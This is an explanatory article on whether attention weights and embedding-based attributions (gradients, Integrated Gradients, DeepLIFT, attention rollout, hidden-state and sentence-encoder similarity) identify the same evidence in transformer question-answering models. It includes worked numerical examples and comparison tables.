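# Do attention weights and embedding-based attributions identify the same evidence in transformer question answering models?

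## What are attention weights and embedding-based attributions, and what counts as agreement?

A transformer is a neural network that splits a text into small units and repeatedly passes information between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all of today's large language models build on it. One of the most common uses of these models is answering questions from a supplied text (the context), such as a news article, a contract or a set of search results. Anyone checking an answer will want to know which words or passages it came from.

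An attribution gives each token, sentence or passage of the context a score meant to show how much it accounts for the answer, and sorting the scores produces a ranking. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as distributing credit or blame for one prediction among the parts of the input. Two obvious sources for these scores are a transformer's attention weights and the vectors it uses to represent tokens. Attention weights are shares between 0 and 1 that determine how much each position draws on each other position as the model processes the text. Researchers have built several kinds of attribution from the token vectors. Whether the two approaches identify the same evidence depends on the model, the task, and what a researcher means by "embedding-based" and "agree".

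### Inside a transformer

A transformer reads text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. BERT, the Google model that dominated question answering research for several years after 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, and adds information about the token's position. The resulting vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers; the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024.

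Each layer replaces every token's vector with a new one, called the token's hidden state, that takes the other tokens into account. The looked-up embedding of "practice" is the same in every sentence, but its hidden state differs between a sentence about football and one about medicine because the layers have mixed in information from the other words.

Most of that mixing happens through attention. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position (multiplying matching entries and adding up), divides each result by the square root of d, the length of the keys, and passes the results through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied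 by its share. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The attention weights are the output of the softmax, before multiplication by V. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a reasonable range. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large values would push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls. Their keys had 64 entries, so they divided by 8.

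A layer runs this operation several times in parallel, and each parallel copy, called an attention head, has its own learned matrices. The smaller BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, which makes 144 separate attention weights from any one token to any other, and the larger has 384. Because no single weight represents the attention between an answer and a context word, anyone ranking words by attention has to choose a head, average over heads, or combine layers in some way. Two studies of attention may have made quite different choices.

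The direction of attention also affects what a hidden state contains. In BERT, every token can attend to every other. Models that generate text from left to right block attention to later positions, so a token's hidden state contains nothing about what follows it. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer containing "one million dollars", where the model has no access at the position of "one" to "million dollars" or the year that comes after. Similarly, if the document comes before the question in the prompt, the model computes the document's hidden states without any information about the question.

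### Marked spans and written answers

Older and newer systems answer questions in different ways, and an attribution has a different job in each.

BERT-style question answering is extractive, meaning that the model answers by selecting a span of the passage it is given. The standard dataset, SQuAD, pairs about 100,000 questions with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. Devlin and colleagues join the question and passage into one sequence and add only two new vectors, a start vector S and an end vector E. If Tᵢ is the final hidden state of token i, the probability that the answer starts at token i is exp(S·Tᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(S·Tⱼ) over all tokens j. The end probability is computed the same way, using E. The model returns the span with the highest combined start and end score, among spans whose end does not come before their start.

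The location of such an answer doesn't show how the model reached it. One SQuAD question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" In the passage, the Panthers practised at the San Jose State practice facility and stayed at the San Jose Marriott, while the Broncos practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. A model that marks "Stanford University" is correct, and an attribution should show whether the word "Broncos" influenced that choice.

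A large language model instead writes its answer one token at a time, and it doesn't have to use the words of the context. It can paraphrase, merge two documents, or rely on what it learned in training. Even so, Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024), in *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*, observed that answers often consist of verbatim stretches of the source joined by what they call "glue text". Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, call a language model's answer "extractive" if it takes its words directly from the context, and "abstractive" if its words need not appear there. This newer work therefore uses "extractive" to describe a particular answer, whereas the BERT literature uses it to describe a limit on what the model can output.

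Generated answers also give researchers more to explain than a span model's single answer score. Each token has its own probability, and parts of the same sentence may rely on different documents, so researchers usually compute attributions for one chosen part of the answer at a time.

### Three meanings of "embedding-based"

The phrase covers three families of method that share little beyond the use of vectors.

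Embedding-gradient attribution uses the gradient of the answer's score with respect to a token's input embedding, which describes how the score would respond to a tiny change in that embedding. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding as the word's importance. They use this to approximate the change in the model's confidence when each word is deleted in turn, because deletion needs a separate run of the model for each word, while the gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass.

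Hidden-state similarity traces an answer to document tokens without using gradients. Phukan and colleagues run the document, question and answer through the language model together and take the hidden states at a chosen layer. They then compute the cosine similarity between the hidden states of answer tokens and document tokens (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way). The method treats the document tokens whose hidden states are most similar to those of the answer as its source.

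Sentence-encoder similarity does not use the answering model. A separate network, trained to place sentences of similar meaning near each other, turns the answer and each piece of the context into vectors, and the method selects the piece whose vector is nearest the answer's. *SAFE* (2025), a system that attaches references to sentences as a model writes them, uses the simplest form of this method, matching each sentence to its single closest reference. The paper notes that this approach cannot assign two references to a sentence or detect a sentence that should have none. The size of the pieces also matters. In *LMLineage* (2026), a system for tracing the sources of what AI agents write, 84.5% of sentences were more similar to a short window of text than to the whole document. In another *LMLineage* test, randomly replacing three quarters of the tokens in a text lowered the similarity only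 from 1.00 to 0.95, while measures based on shared words fell to 0.26. *LMLineage* counts this as robustness, but it also suggests that the similarity score is a poor guide to which words mattered.

An encoder of this kind would give an answer the same scores no matter which language model or person wrote it. It can find a passage that resembles the answer, but it can't show what the model did with that passage. Gradients and hidden states can come from the answering model itself. Providers of proprietary models do not expose attention weights, so Ding and colleagues run the finished text through an open model. The resulting attribution describes how the open model processes an answer that another model wrote.

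A result for one family is therefore weak evidence about another. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden-state similarity in Llama-3-8B with similarity from an OpenAI text-embedding model on QuoteSum, a set of questions whose answers combine quotations from several passages. Over 1,319 examples, hidden-state similarity found the right passage 83.9% of the time and the text-embedding model 53.4%. On a second dataset, Verifiability-Granular, the two were almost level in the paper's table, at 70.8% and 70.1%, though the margins given in the paper's text do not match that table. So the size of the gap between these two embedding-based methods also varies by dataset. Basu and colleagues also treat the families as separate, testing a sentence encoder and embedding gradients as two baselines against a single attention head.

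### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be judged on its faithfulness or its plausibility. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model's answer depends on, and plausibility is how well it matches the evidence a person would mark. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which opened a long debate over attention as explanation, uses "faithfulness" in this sense when it asks whether attention weights indicate why a model made its prediction.

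The Broncos question shows that an importance score can be accurate about a model and still look wrong to a human reader. Feng and colleagues took the question from SQuAD and repeatedly deleted its least important word, as measured by the gradient, while leaving the passage unchanged. Their model was DrQA, a reading system that predates the use of transformers for this task. The first word deleted was "Broncos", which left "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" The model still marked "Stanford University", and its confidence moved from 0.90 to 0.92 for the start of the span and from 0.89 to 0.88 for the end. The low score for "Broncos" was therefore accurate, since the model didn't need the word. It looks absurd to a human reader because the question doesn't identify the team without it.

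Across SQuAD, the procedure cut questions to 2.3 words on average without changing the model's answer. Crowd workers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.6 on the full questions to 31.7 on the shortened ones. An attribution that seems implausible to people may therefore be faithful, because the model may rely on words that people would not find sufficient.

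Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. To test plausibility, researchers compare the attribution with human annotations. To test faithfulness, they use ablation, removing the highly scored text or disabling part of the model and measuring how the answer's probability changes. These tests are easy to confuse. QuoteSum, for instance, records which passage each quotation came from, but people wrote its answers, and the model under study only processes them afterwards. A high score therefore means that the model's internals match the human writer's sources. It doesn't show what the model would have relied on in an answer of its own.

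Agreement between two methods is a third property, and it guarantees neither of the others. Two attributions can agree because both describe the model accurately, or because both give high scores to the same conspicuous words for unrelated reasons. When they disagree, both may be accurate about different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method rests on its own assumptions, for example about what it means for a word to be absent.

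### Measuring agreement

Suppose a model answers the Broncos question correctly, and two methods rank four words from the sentence "The Broncos practiced at Stanford University". In this made-up example, attention ranks them Stanford, Broncos, practiced, at, while gradients rank them Broncos, Stanford, practiced, at.

Kendall's tau compares the two rankings pair by pair. A pair of words is concordant if both methods put them in the same order and discordant if they do not. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Here the four words make six pairs, and the methods differ only on the order of Stanford and Broncos, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, define agreement as the average tau over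 many examples, although they also argue that a low value is no reason to reject an attention-based explanation.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that both methods have in common. In the example, the overlap is zero for k = 1, because the top token is the answer under attention and the clue that identifies it under gradients. For k = 2, the overlap is complete.

Pearson correlation and Jensen-Shannon divergence depend on the scores themselves, not just their ranks. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the two sets as probability distributions a and b, averages them into a midpoint m, and takes their mean divergence from it, ½KL(a‖m) + ½KL(b‖m), where KL(a‖m) is the sum of a·ln(a/m) over all tokens. With natural logarithms, the result is 0 for identical distributions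 and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Attention weights from one head already form a distribution. Gradients can be negative, so a researcher has to convert them to positive shares first, and the choice of conversion can affect the result.

Two versions of the example, with the same rankings but different scores, show what the scores add. In the even version, each method gives its four words scores of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, in order of rank. In the peaked version, the scores are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01.

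| Measure | Even scores | Peaked scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | −0.25 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.002 | 0.44 |
| Same sentence selected | yes | yes |

One small swap at the top of the list counts as near-perfect agreement, total disagreement or something in between, depending on which row's measure is used. All the figures are correct, but which one matters depends on what users are shown. Top-1 overlap matters when they see a single highlighted word and can be ignored when they see a highlighted sentence.

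The same kind of conflict occurs in real data. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention weights with gradient-based importance scores in an image model, using 10,000 test images. For most images, Kendall's tau was about 0.05, meaning almost no relationship, while cosine similarity was above 0.7. This may be partly because cosine similarity between two lists of positive numbers tends to be high whatever their order.

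On long texts, tau mostly measures whether two methods agree on the order of words that neither ranks highly. The CNN news articles that Jain and Wallace used for question answering average 761 tokens. An article of that length has 289,180 pairs of tokens, and about 97% of them include no token from a given method's top ten. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) argues that the tail of the ranking adds noise, and reports Pearson correlation and Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) uses a version of Kendall's correlation weighted by attention scores, so that a swap near the top counts more than one near the bottom.

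Top-k overlap leaves out low-ranked tokens, but it depends on k. In work on natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that methods with low or medium agreement agreed more as k grew. Some of that increase is expected because overlap rises with k even between random rankings. Two random rankings of 20 tokens share on average a quarter of their top five, half of their top ten, and all of their tokens at k = 20.

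For large language models, the usual unit is larger than a token. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found that the cited unit was a whole document in 43% of them, a paragraph in 40%, a sentence in 12% and a token in 2%. With units that large, the natural measure of agreement is whether two methods select the same passage. Ding and colleagues add up the token scores within each passage and pick the passage with the highest total. This standard is easy to meet. Both methods in the Broncos example choose the same sentence under either set of scores, and any two methods agree perfectly if the context has only one passage.

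Most of these studies report accuracy, the share of cases in which a method picks the passage that a human annotator labelled, rather than comparing the methods' selections with each other. Accuracy alone does not determine how often the methods agree. If attention and hidden-state similarity each pick the labelled passage 80% of the time, they could agree in anywhere from 60% to 100% of cases.

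## How does each method turn a model's internals into a ranking of the evidence?

Every attribution starts from a chosen part of the answer and a chosen unit of context. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that when a model writes out its reasoning first, its final answer often condenses that reasoning, so the answer may draw most directly on the reasoning rather than the context.

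### Attention in a single layer

The simplest attention-based ranking takes one layer and averages its heads. If A⁽ʰ⁾ᵢⱼ is the attention weight that head h uses for context token j when the model produces answer token i, and the layer has H heads, the score is

Sᵢⱼ = (1/H) Σₕ A⁽ʰ⁾ᵢⱼ

Ding and colleagues apply this to a layer just above the middle of the model, layer 17 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 15 of 28 in Qwen2 7B. Models that write from left to right predict each token from the hidden state of the token before it, so the weights used to predict "Stanford" are one position earlier. The model computes those weights before it selects a word, so they would have been the same if it had then written "San Jose".

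This gives a row of weights for each answer token, and the rows must be combined into one ranking for the whole answer. Ding and colleagues keep the two highest weights in each row and add up those that fall on each context token. Suppose the two highest weights for "Stanford" fall on "Stanford" (0.30) and "at" (0.12) in the passage, and those for "University" fall on "University" (0.25) and "Stanford" (0.20). The ranking is then "Stanford" (0.50), "University" (0.25) and "at" (0.12). The two highest weights can also fall on question tokens, and if both do, that answer token adds no evidence from the context.

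The scores are added up by passage, so without the cut-off, a long passage could outrank a short one through many small weights. For example, a 100-token passage with a weight of 0.004 on every token would total 0.40 and outrank a ten-token passage with 0.03 on every token, which would total 0.30. The method also discards any selected token that has no other selected token nearby, to filter out attention sinks. These are isolated tokens, such as punctuation marks or the start-of-text marker, that receive large weights despite carrying little meaning.

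Averaging attention across heads can hide a head that locates the evidence. Suppose all 12 heads in a layer put 0.10 of their attention on "the", and one of them puts its remaining 0.90 on "Broncos" while the other eleven put none there. The averages are 0.10 for "the" and 0.075 for "Broncos", so "the" ranks higher.

Reading a single head avoids this problem if it is known which head to read. Basu and colleagues first extract a circuit, the set of model components responsible for extractive answers, and then find a few attention heads in it whose weights reliably point to the source. Their method, AttnAttrib, gets its attribution from the forward pass the model already makes. Finding the heads takes most of the work, and there is no reason to expect the same head numbers to work in a different model.

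The main practical drawback of attention methods in general is their memory use. A 2,000-token text has 4 million attention weights per head in every layer. Ding and colleagues compute only the rows they need, about 100,000 weights per head for a 50-token answer, and stop running the model once it has produced the inputs to the chosen layer. With Qwen2 7B on QuoteSum, this took 22.7 milliseconds per answer span, compared with 141.9 milliseconds for an implementation using the standard Hugging Face library.

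### Attention rollout

By the middle of a model, the hidden state at each position already contains information from many tokens. An attention weight on the position of "Broncos" in layer 17 therefore applies to all the information accumulated at that position over the previous 16 layers, which may be only partly about the word "Broncos". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input tokens.

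Their starting point is the residual connection. A transformer layer adds the output of attention to the vector that was already at each position, so some of the old content always survives. If V is the stack of vectors entering a layer and A is the layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads, they approximate the vectors leaving it as V + AV, or (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. Each row of A + I adds up to 2, so they halve it to get shares again:

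Â = (A + I)/2

Rollout multiplies these matrices together, with later layers on the left:

R = Â_L … Â₂Â₁

Rᵢⱼ is the share of position i's final vector that the method traces to input token j. The method calculates it by multiplying the shares along each route from i down to j, then adding the products for all routes.

Here is the calculation for two tokens and two layers. Let the attention matrices be

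A₁ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]] and A₂ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9]],

where each inner bracket is one token's row. Adding the identity matrix and halving gives

Â₁ = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]] and Â₂ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.05, 0.95]].

The first entry of the product Â₂Â₁ is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725, and the whole result is

R = [[0.725, 0.275], [0.235, 0.765]].

In layer 2 alone, the first token's attention is split evenly between the two inputs, so raw attention can't rank them. Rollout assigns 0.725 to the first input and 0.275 to the second. Without the residual connection, multiplying A₂ by A₁ directly would give 0.6 and 0.4.

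Rollout assumes an even split between old and new content, but the two vectors that a layer adds together can differ greatly in length. Some versions, such as *GMAR* (2025), a method for image models that also uses gradients, skip the halving and write each factor as A + I, which doubles every score once per layer and leaves the ranking unchanged. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes every position separately after attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the hidden states develop.

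Someone using rollout must also choose which rows of R to read. Abnar and Zuidema use the row for a special classification token, because their model computes its prediction from that token's final vector. For a BERT-style answer span, the natural choice is the rows for the span's first and last tokens, because their final hidden states produce the start and end scores.

Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours early tokens in models that write from left to right. In a two-token example, the first token can attend only to itself, while the second divides its attention evenly between the two in every layer. After the halving step, the second token keeps 0.75 of its own content per layer and takes 0.25 from the first. After 12 layers, the second token's share of its own vector is 0.75¹², or about 3%, and the first token accounts for the other 97%. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for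 how many positions each token can attend to.

*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative models by appending the answer to the prompt and combining attention only over the answer's positions. In its image tests, large scores were still concentrated on the last two patches of the image, which the paper suggests may be because later positions are blocked. *AtMan* also notes that rollout does not use the model's output probabilities. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes the same property in an image classifier, where the rollout scores do not depend on which class the model predicts.

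According to Abnar and Zuidema, rollout takes on the order of d·n² steps to follow one output position down through d layers of n tokens. But it needs the complete attention matrix of every layer, because information may pass through any position on its way up, so Ding and colleagues' shortcut of computing only the answer's rows doesn't work here. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest flow from the output to each input token. Its running time grows as d²·n⁴, and *AtMan* rules it out for large language models.

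### Gradient times input

Gradient methods start from a number F, the model's score for the answer, and measure how it responds to the input embeddings. If token i's embedding has entries eᵢ₁, eᵢ₂ and so on, its gradient-times-input score is

Σₖ eᵢₖ · ∂F/∂eᵢₖ

This is the dot product that Feng and colleagues used to shorten the Broncos question. In the smaller BERT, it sums 768 products into one number per token. A positive number suggests that the token raises the answer's score, and a negative number suggests that it lowers the score. Products can cancel within a token. If the only nonzero products are +3 and −3, they sum to 0 even though the token affects the model in two ways. Taking the Euclidean length of the vector of products (about 4.2 here) would rank the token higher but lose the sign.

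The choice of F also affects the scores. Probabilities level off near 1, so an input's score can fall when another input supports the same output. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this by passing the sum of two inputs through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With inputs of 100 and 0, the output rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and the first input gets the whole credit of 0.5. With inputs of 100 and 100, the output is still about 1, so each input gets 0.25. If F is instead the logit, the number that goes into the sigmoid, the first input gets 100 in both cases.

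Logits need an adjustment when several options compete, because a context word might raise the start score of every token in the passage by the same amount without changing the probabilities. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, subtract each input's average contribution across all the options, so such a word scores zero.

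Gradient times input is a linear estimate of how much F would fall if the embedding were replaced with zeros, and it can be badly wrong where F is flat. Suppose a passage states the answer twice, x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two statements, and F is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1. When both statements are at full strength (x₁ = x₂ = 1), a small change in either one leaves F at 1, so both gradients and both scores are zero. Deleting either statement alone also leaves F at 1.

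### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

Two methods deal with flat regions by comparing the input with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x and averages the gradient along the way. The score of entry k is

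(xₖ − x′ₖ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xₖ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Adding up the entries of a token's embedding gives the token's score, and the scores of all tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the example of the repeated statement, with zero as the baseline, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each statement gets 0.5, and the total is the correct 1.

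A product is another simple case in which the methods differ. Let F = x₁·x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (2, 3), so that F rises from 0 to 6. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight path between them, where the inputs are (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, or 3α, which averages 1.5. Multiplying by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives 3. The gradient with respect to x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by 3 also gives 3. The two scores add up to 6. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the end of the path, (3, 2), and gives each input 6, for a total of 12. Each score correctly predicts the effect of setting that input alone to zero, which removes all 6, but the total counts the joint effect twice.

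Computers approximate the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, and recommend checking that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the product example, taking the gradient at the end of each step gives a total of 6.30 with 20 steps and 6.02 with 300. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, so a 20-token answer with 100 steps per token requires 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes.

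The baseline affects the ranking more than the number of steps does. Sarpong and Commey use a product to show that moving the baseline can shift all the credit to one input. In the example above, moving it from (0, 0) to (2, 0) leaves F(x) − F(x′) at 6 but changes the scores from (3, 3) to (0, 6), because x₁ no longer differs from its baseline. In question answering, a baseline that blanks out both the question and the passage splits the credit between them, while one that blanks out only the passage gives every question token a score of exactly zero and the passage all the credit.

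For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings as the baseline. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for a software library of attribution methods, instead replaces every question and passage token with BERT's padding token and keeps the markers that separate them. In its example, BERT correctly answers "What is important to us?" with "to include, empower and support humans of all kinds", taken from a one-sentence text. Because BERT scores the start and end of a span separately, the tutorial computes two attributions. The highest-scoring word is "it" for the start (0.41) and "kinds" for the end (0.49). Both attributions also include question words, which someone ranking the context would have to remove.

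BERT's input embedding is the sum of a word vector, a position vector and a vector that marks the token as part of the question or the passage, and each can have its own attribution. In the tutorial, the position vector of "kinds" has an attribution of 0.85 for the end of the span. The tutorial's code also defines F as the highest start score in the text, whichever token has it. That token may differ between the baseline and the real input, and then the result doesn't explain the score of one fixed answer. Fixing the token in advance avoids this.

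Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method to satisfy certain axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then proved that Integrated Gradients is unique within a class of methods under each of four sets of conditions. These results support the averaging procedure but don't establish which baseline to use.

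DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also explains the difference from a baseline (which they call a reference), but it does not follow a path from one input to the other. It runs the network on both inputs and records how much each internal value changes. It then works backwards from the output and assigns each connection a multiplier, which is the contribution divided by the change in the input. Multipliers combine across layers as gradients do, so one backward pass is enough. For a function with one input, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in input. In the repeated-statement example, the sum x₁ + x₂ changes by 2 and F changes by 1, so the multiplier is 0.5 and each statement scores 0.5, the same as under Integrated Gradients.

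The 2016 version of DeepLIFT has a rule for products, in which each input's multiplier is the other input's reference value plus half of that other input's change. When the inputs to x₁·x₂ change from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the multipliers are 1.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Multiplying these by the changes of 2 and 3 gives each input an attribution of 3, again the same as Integrated Gradients.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can also assign different scores. Suppose an answer needs two clues, with strengths 2 and 3, and its score is the smaller of the two. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule both give the weaker clue 2 and the stronger clue 0. A later DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives each clue 1. Both sets of scores add up to the answer's score of 2, so completeness is no basis for choosing between them.

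DeepLIFT is older than the transformer, and applying it to one takes extra decisions. The product rule fits the step where attention weights multiply value vectors. But attention also has a softmax in every layer, and the DeepLIFT papers discuss softmax only as a network's last step.

In large language models, researchers usually compromise by using gradients that are faster to compute and fewer target tokens. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* first detects the answer tokens that are sensitive to the context, then uses gradient-style scores to match them to retrieved documents. Even so, running a separate backward pass for every target token is slow. A gradient method of this type took 2,921.8 milliseconds per answer span in Ding and colleagues' timing test on QuoteSum, over 100 times as long as their attention method.

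### Hidden-state similarity

The method of Phukan and colleagues uses the hidden states from one layer to identify which answer tokens the model copied and where it copied them from.

To identify which answer tokens were copied from the document, the embedding-based method compares each answer token's hidden state with that of every document token. It marks the answer token as copied if the highest cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. The best threshold is higher for earlier layers.

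To find the source of an answer span S, the method averages the hidden states of its n tokens:

h_S = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

The method picks the document tokens most similar to h_S as anchors and tries windows of text around each anchor, up to a maximum length. It averages the hidden states in each window in the same way and selects the window whose average is most similar to h_S. When the task is to choose among passages, a passage's score is that of its best window. A long passage therefore doesn't gain by accumulating many small scores, as it can when attention weights are summed, though it offers more windows to try.

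Ding and colleagues tested a simplified version with a fixed window of eight tokens, along with a token-by-token variant. The variant computes the cosine between each answer token and each document token, keeps the highest scores for each answer token, and pools them as the attention method does. An example with two-number vectors shows how the results can differ. Suppose the answer tokens have hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5), and the document has tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1), some distance apart, and an unrelated token at (0.7, 0.7). The average has a cosine of 1 with the unrelated token but only 0.71 with each of the two real matches. Token-by-token matching finds both real matches because it keeps the best match for each answer token. Its scores can also be reused for any other span in the same answer, whereas averaging has to be redone for each span. Ding and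 colleagues cite this reuse to explain why their attention method was faster than the averaging method, which took 84.5 milliseconds per span.

Which text counts as similar depends on the layer used. In the larger models that Phukan and colleagues tested, layer 0 contains only the identity of each token, so matching there amounts to searching for the same string. That works if the phrase occurs only once. When it occurred in several passages, early layers were worse than random guessing at picking the right one, while middle or later layers did best because their hidden states reflect the surrounding text. All the models did better on spans near the end of an answer, where the hidden states reflect more preceding text.

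Hidden-state similarity and attention are closely related in Ding and colleagues' settings. In Llama 2 7B, they take hidden states from layer 16 and attention weights from layer 17, which computes its queries and keys from those same hidden states. Attention passes the hidden states through learned matrices before comparing them, while cosine similarity compares them directly. The two methods also use different positions. The attention weights are taken just before the model writes a token, whereas the similarity method uses the hidden state at the token itself, after the model has taken it in as input. That hidden state can't have caused the token, but it can still show which part of the document the model represents in a similar way.

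Cosine similarities, unlike attention weights, don't have to add up to a fixed total, so every passage can score highly at once. This makes no difference when choosing the single best passage, but a system that may cite several needs a cut-off, which Ding and colleagues set at 0.55.

### Sentence-encoder similarity

If u is the encoder's vector for the answer and v its vector for a context sentence, the sentence's score is

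cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. If the answer's vector is (3, 4), a sentence at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and a sentence at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.60. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers per vector, but the calculation is the same.

The remaining choices are how to word the answer and how to divide the context. If the encoder is given only "Stanford University", any sentence about the university might score well. Encoding "The Broncos practised at Stanford University" adds the detail that separates the right sentence from the others, but someone has to write the fuller version or build it from the question. The context can be split into sentences, paragraphs or fixed-length chunks, and Phukan and colleagues point out that the attribution can never be more precise than these pieces.

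The encoder runs once for each piece of context and once for each answer, so 1,000 sentences and five answers take 1,005 passes. A system can store the sentence vectors and reuse them for later questions. Adding another answer then takes one more pass and 1,000 cosine calculations.

Some methods fall between the families. Ding and colleagues also tried JinaBERT, a separate encoder that uses the text on both sides of each token. In one version, they compared JinaBERT's hidden states token by token instead of reducing each sentence to one vector. In another, they used its attention weights. The calculations are the same as in hidden-state similarity and head-averaged attention, but the internals come from a model that did not generate the answer.

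### The methods compared

A negative gradient score means that a token counts against the answer, whereas a negative cosine means only that two vectors point in different directions. A sentence that contradicts the answer can still have a high cosine because it uses the same words.

| Method | What it reads | Signed scores? | Depends on the chosen answer? | Backward pass? | Access to the answering model |
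|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-averaged attention | Attention weights in one layer | No | Only through its position and any earlier answer words | No | Attention weights |
| Single attention head | One head's attention weights | No | Only through its position and any earlier answer words | No | Attention weights, plus a search for the head |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights in every layer | No | Only through its position and any earlier answer words | No | Attention weights |
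| Gradient times input | Input embeddings and the gradient of the answer's score | Yes | Yes, through its score | One per target | Embeddings and gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at many points between baseline and input | Yes | Yes, through its score | One per step and target | Embeddings and gradients |
| DeepLIFT | Internal values for the input and the reference | Yes | Yes, through its score | One per target | All internal values |
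| Hidden-state similarity | Hidden states in one layer | Yes, but negative means only dissimilar | Yes, through its wording | No | Hidden states |
| Sentence-encoder similarity | The text of the answer and context | Yes, but negative means only dissimilar | Yes, through its wording | No | None |

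## Why can attention and embeddings point to different words?

Suppose an attention head gives the word "at" a weight of 0.7 and "Stanford" a weight of 0.3. With a weight of 1, the value vector of "at" would add 0.1 to the answer's score and that of "Stanford" would add 2.0. With the actual weights, "at" adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and "Stanford" adds 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.60. So "at" correctly ranks first by attention weight, even though "Stanford" contributes far more to the score.

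### The vector behind the weight

An attention weight leaves out the size and direction of the vector it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a way to put the size back. They write a head's output at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, xⱼ is the hidden state entering the layer at position j, and f is the head's transformation of that state (the value matrix, followed by a matrix that returns the result to the model's full width). They measure a token's contribution as the length of its weighted vector, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, so a large weight on a very short vector counts for little.

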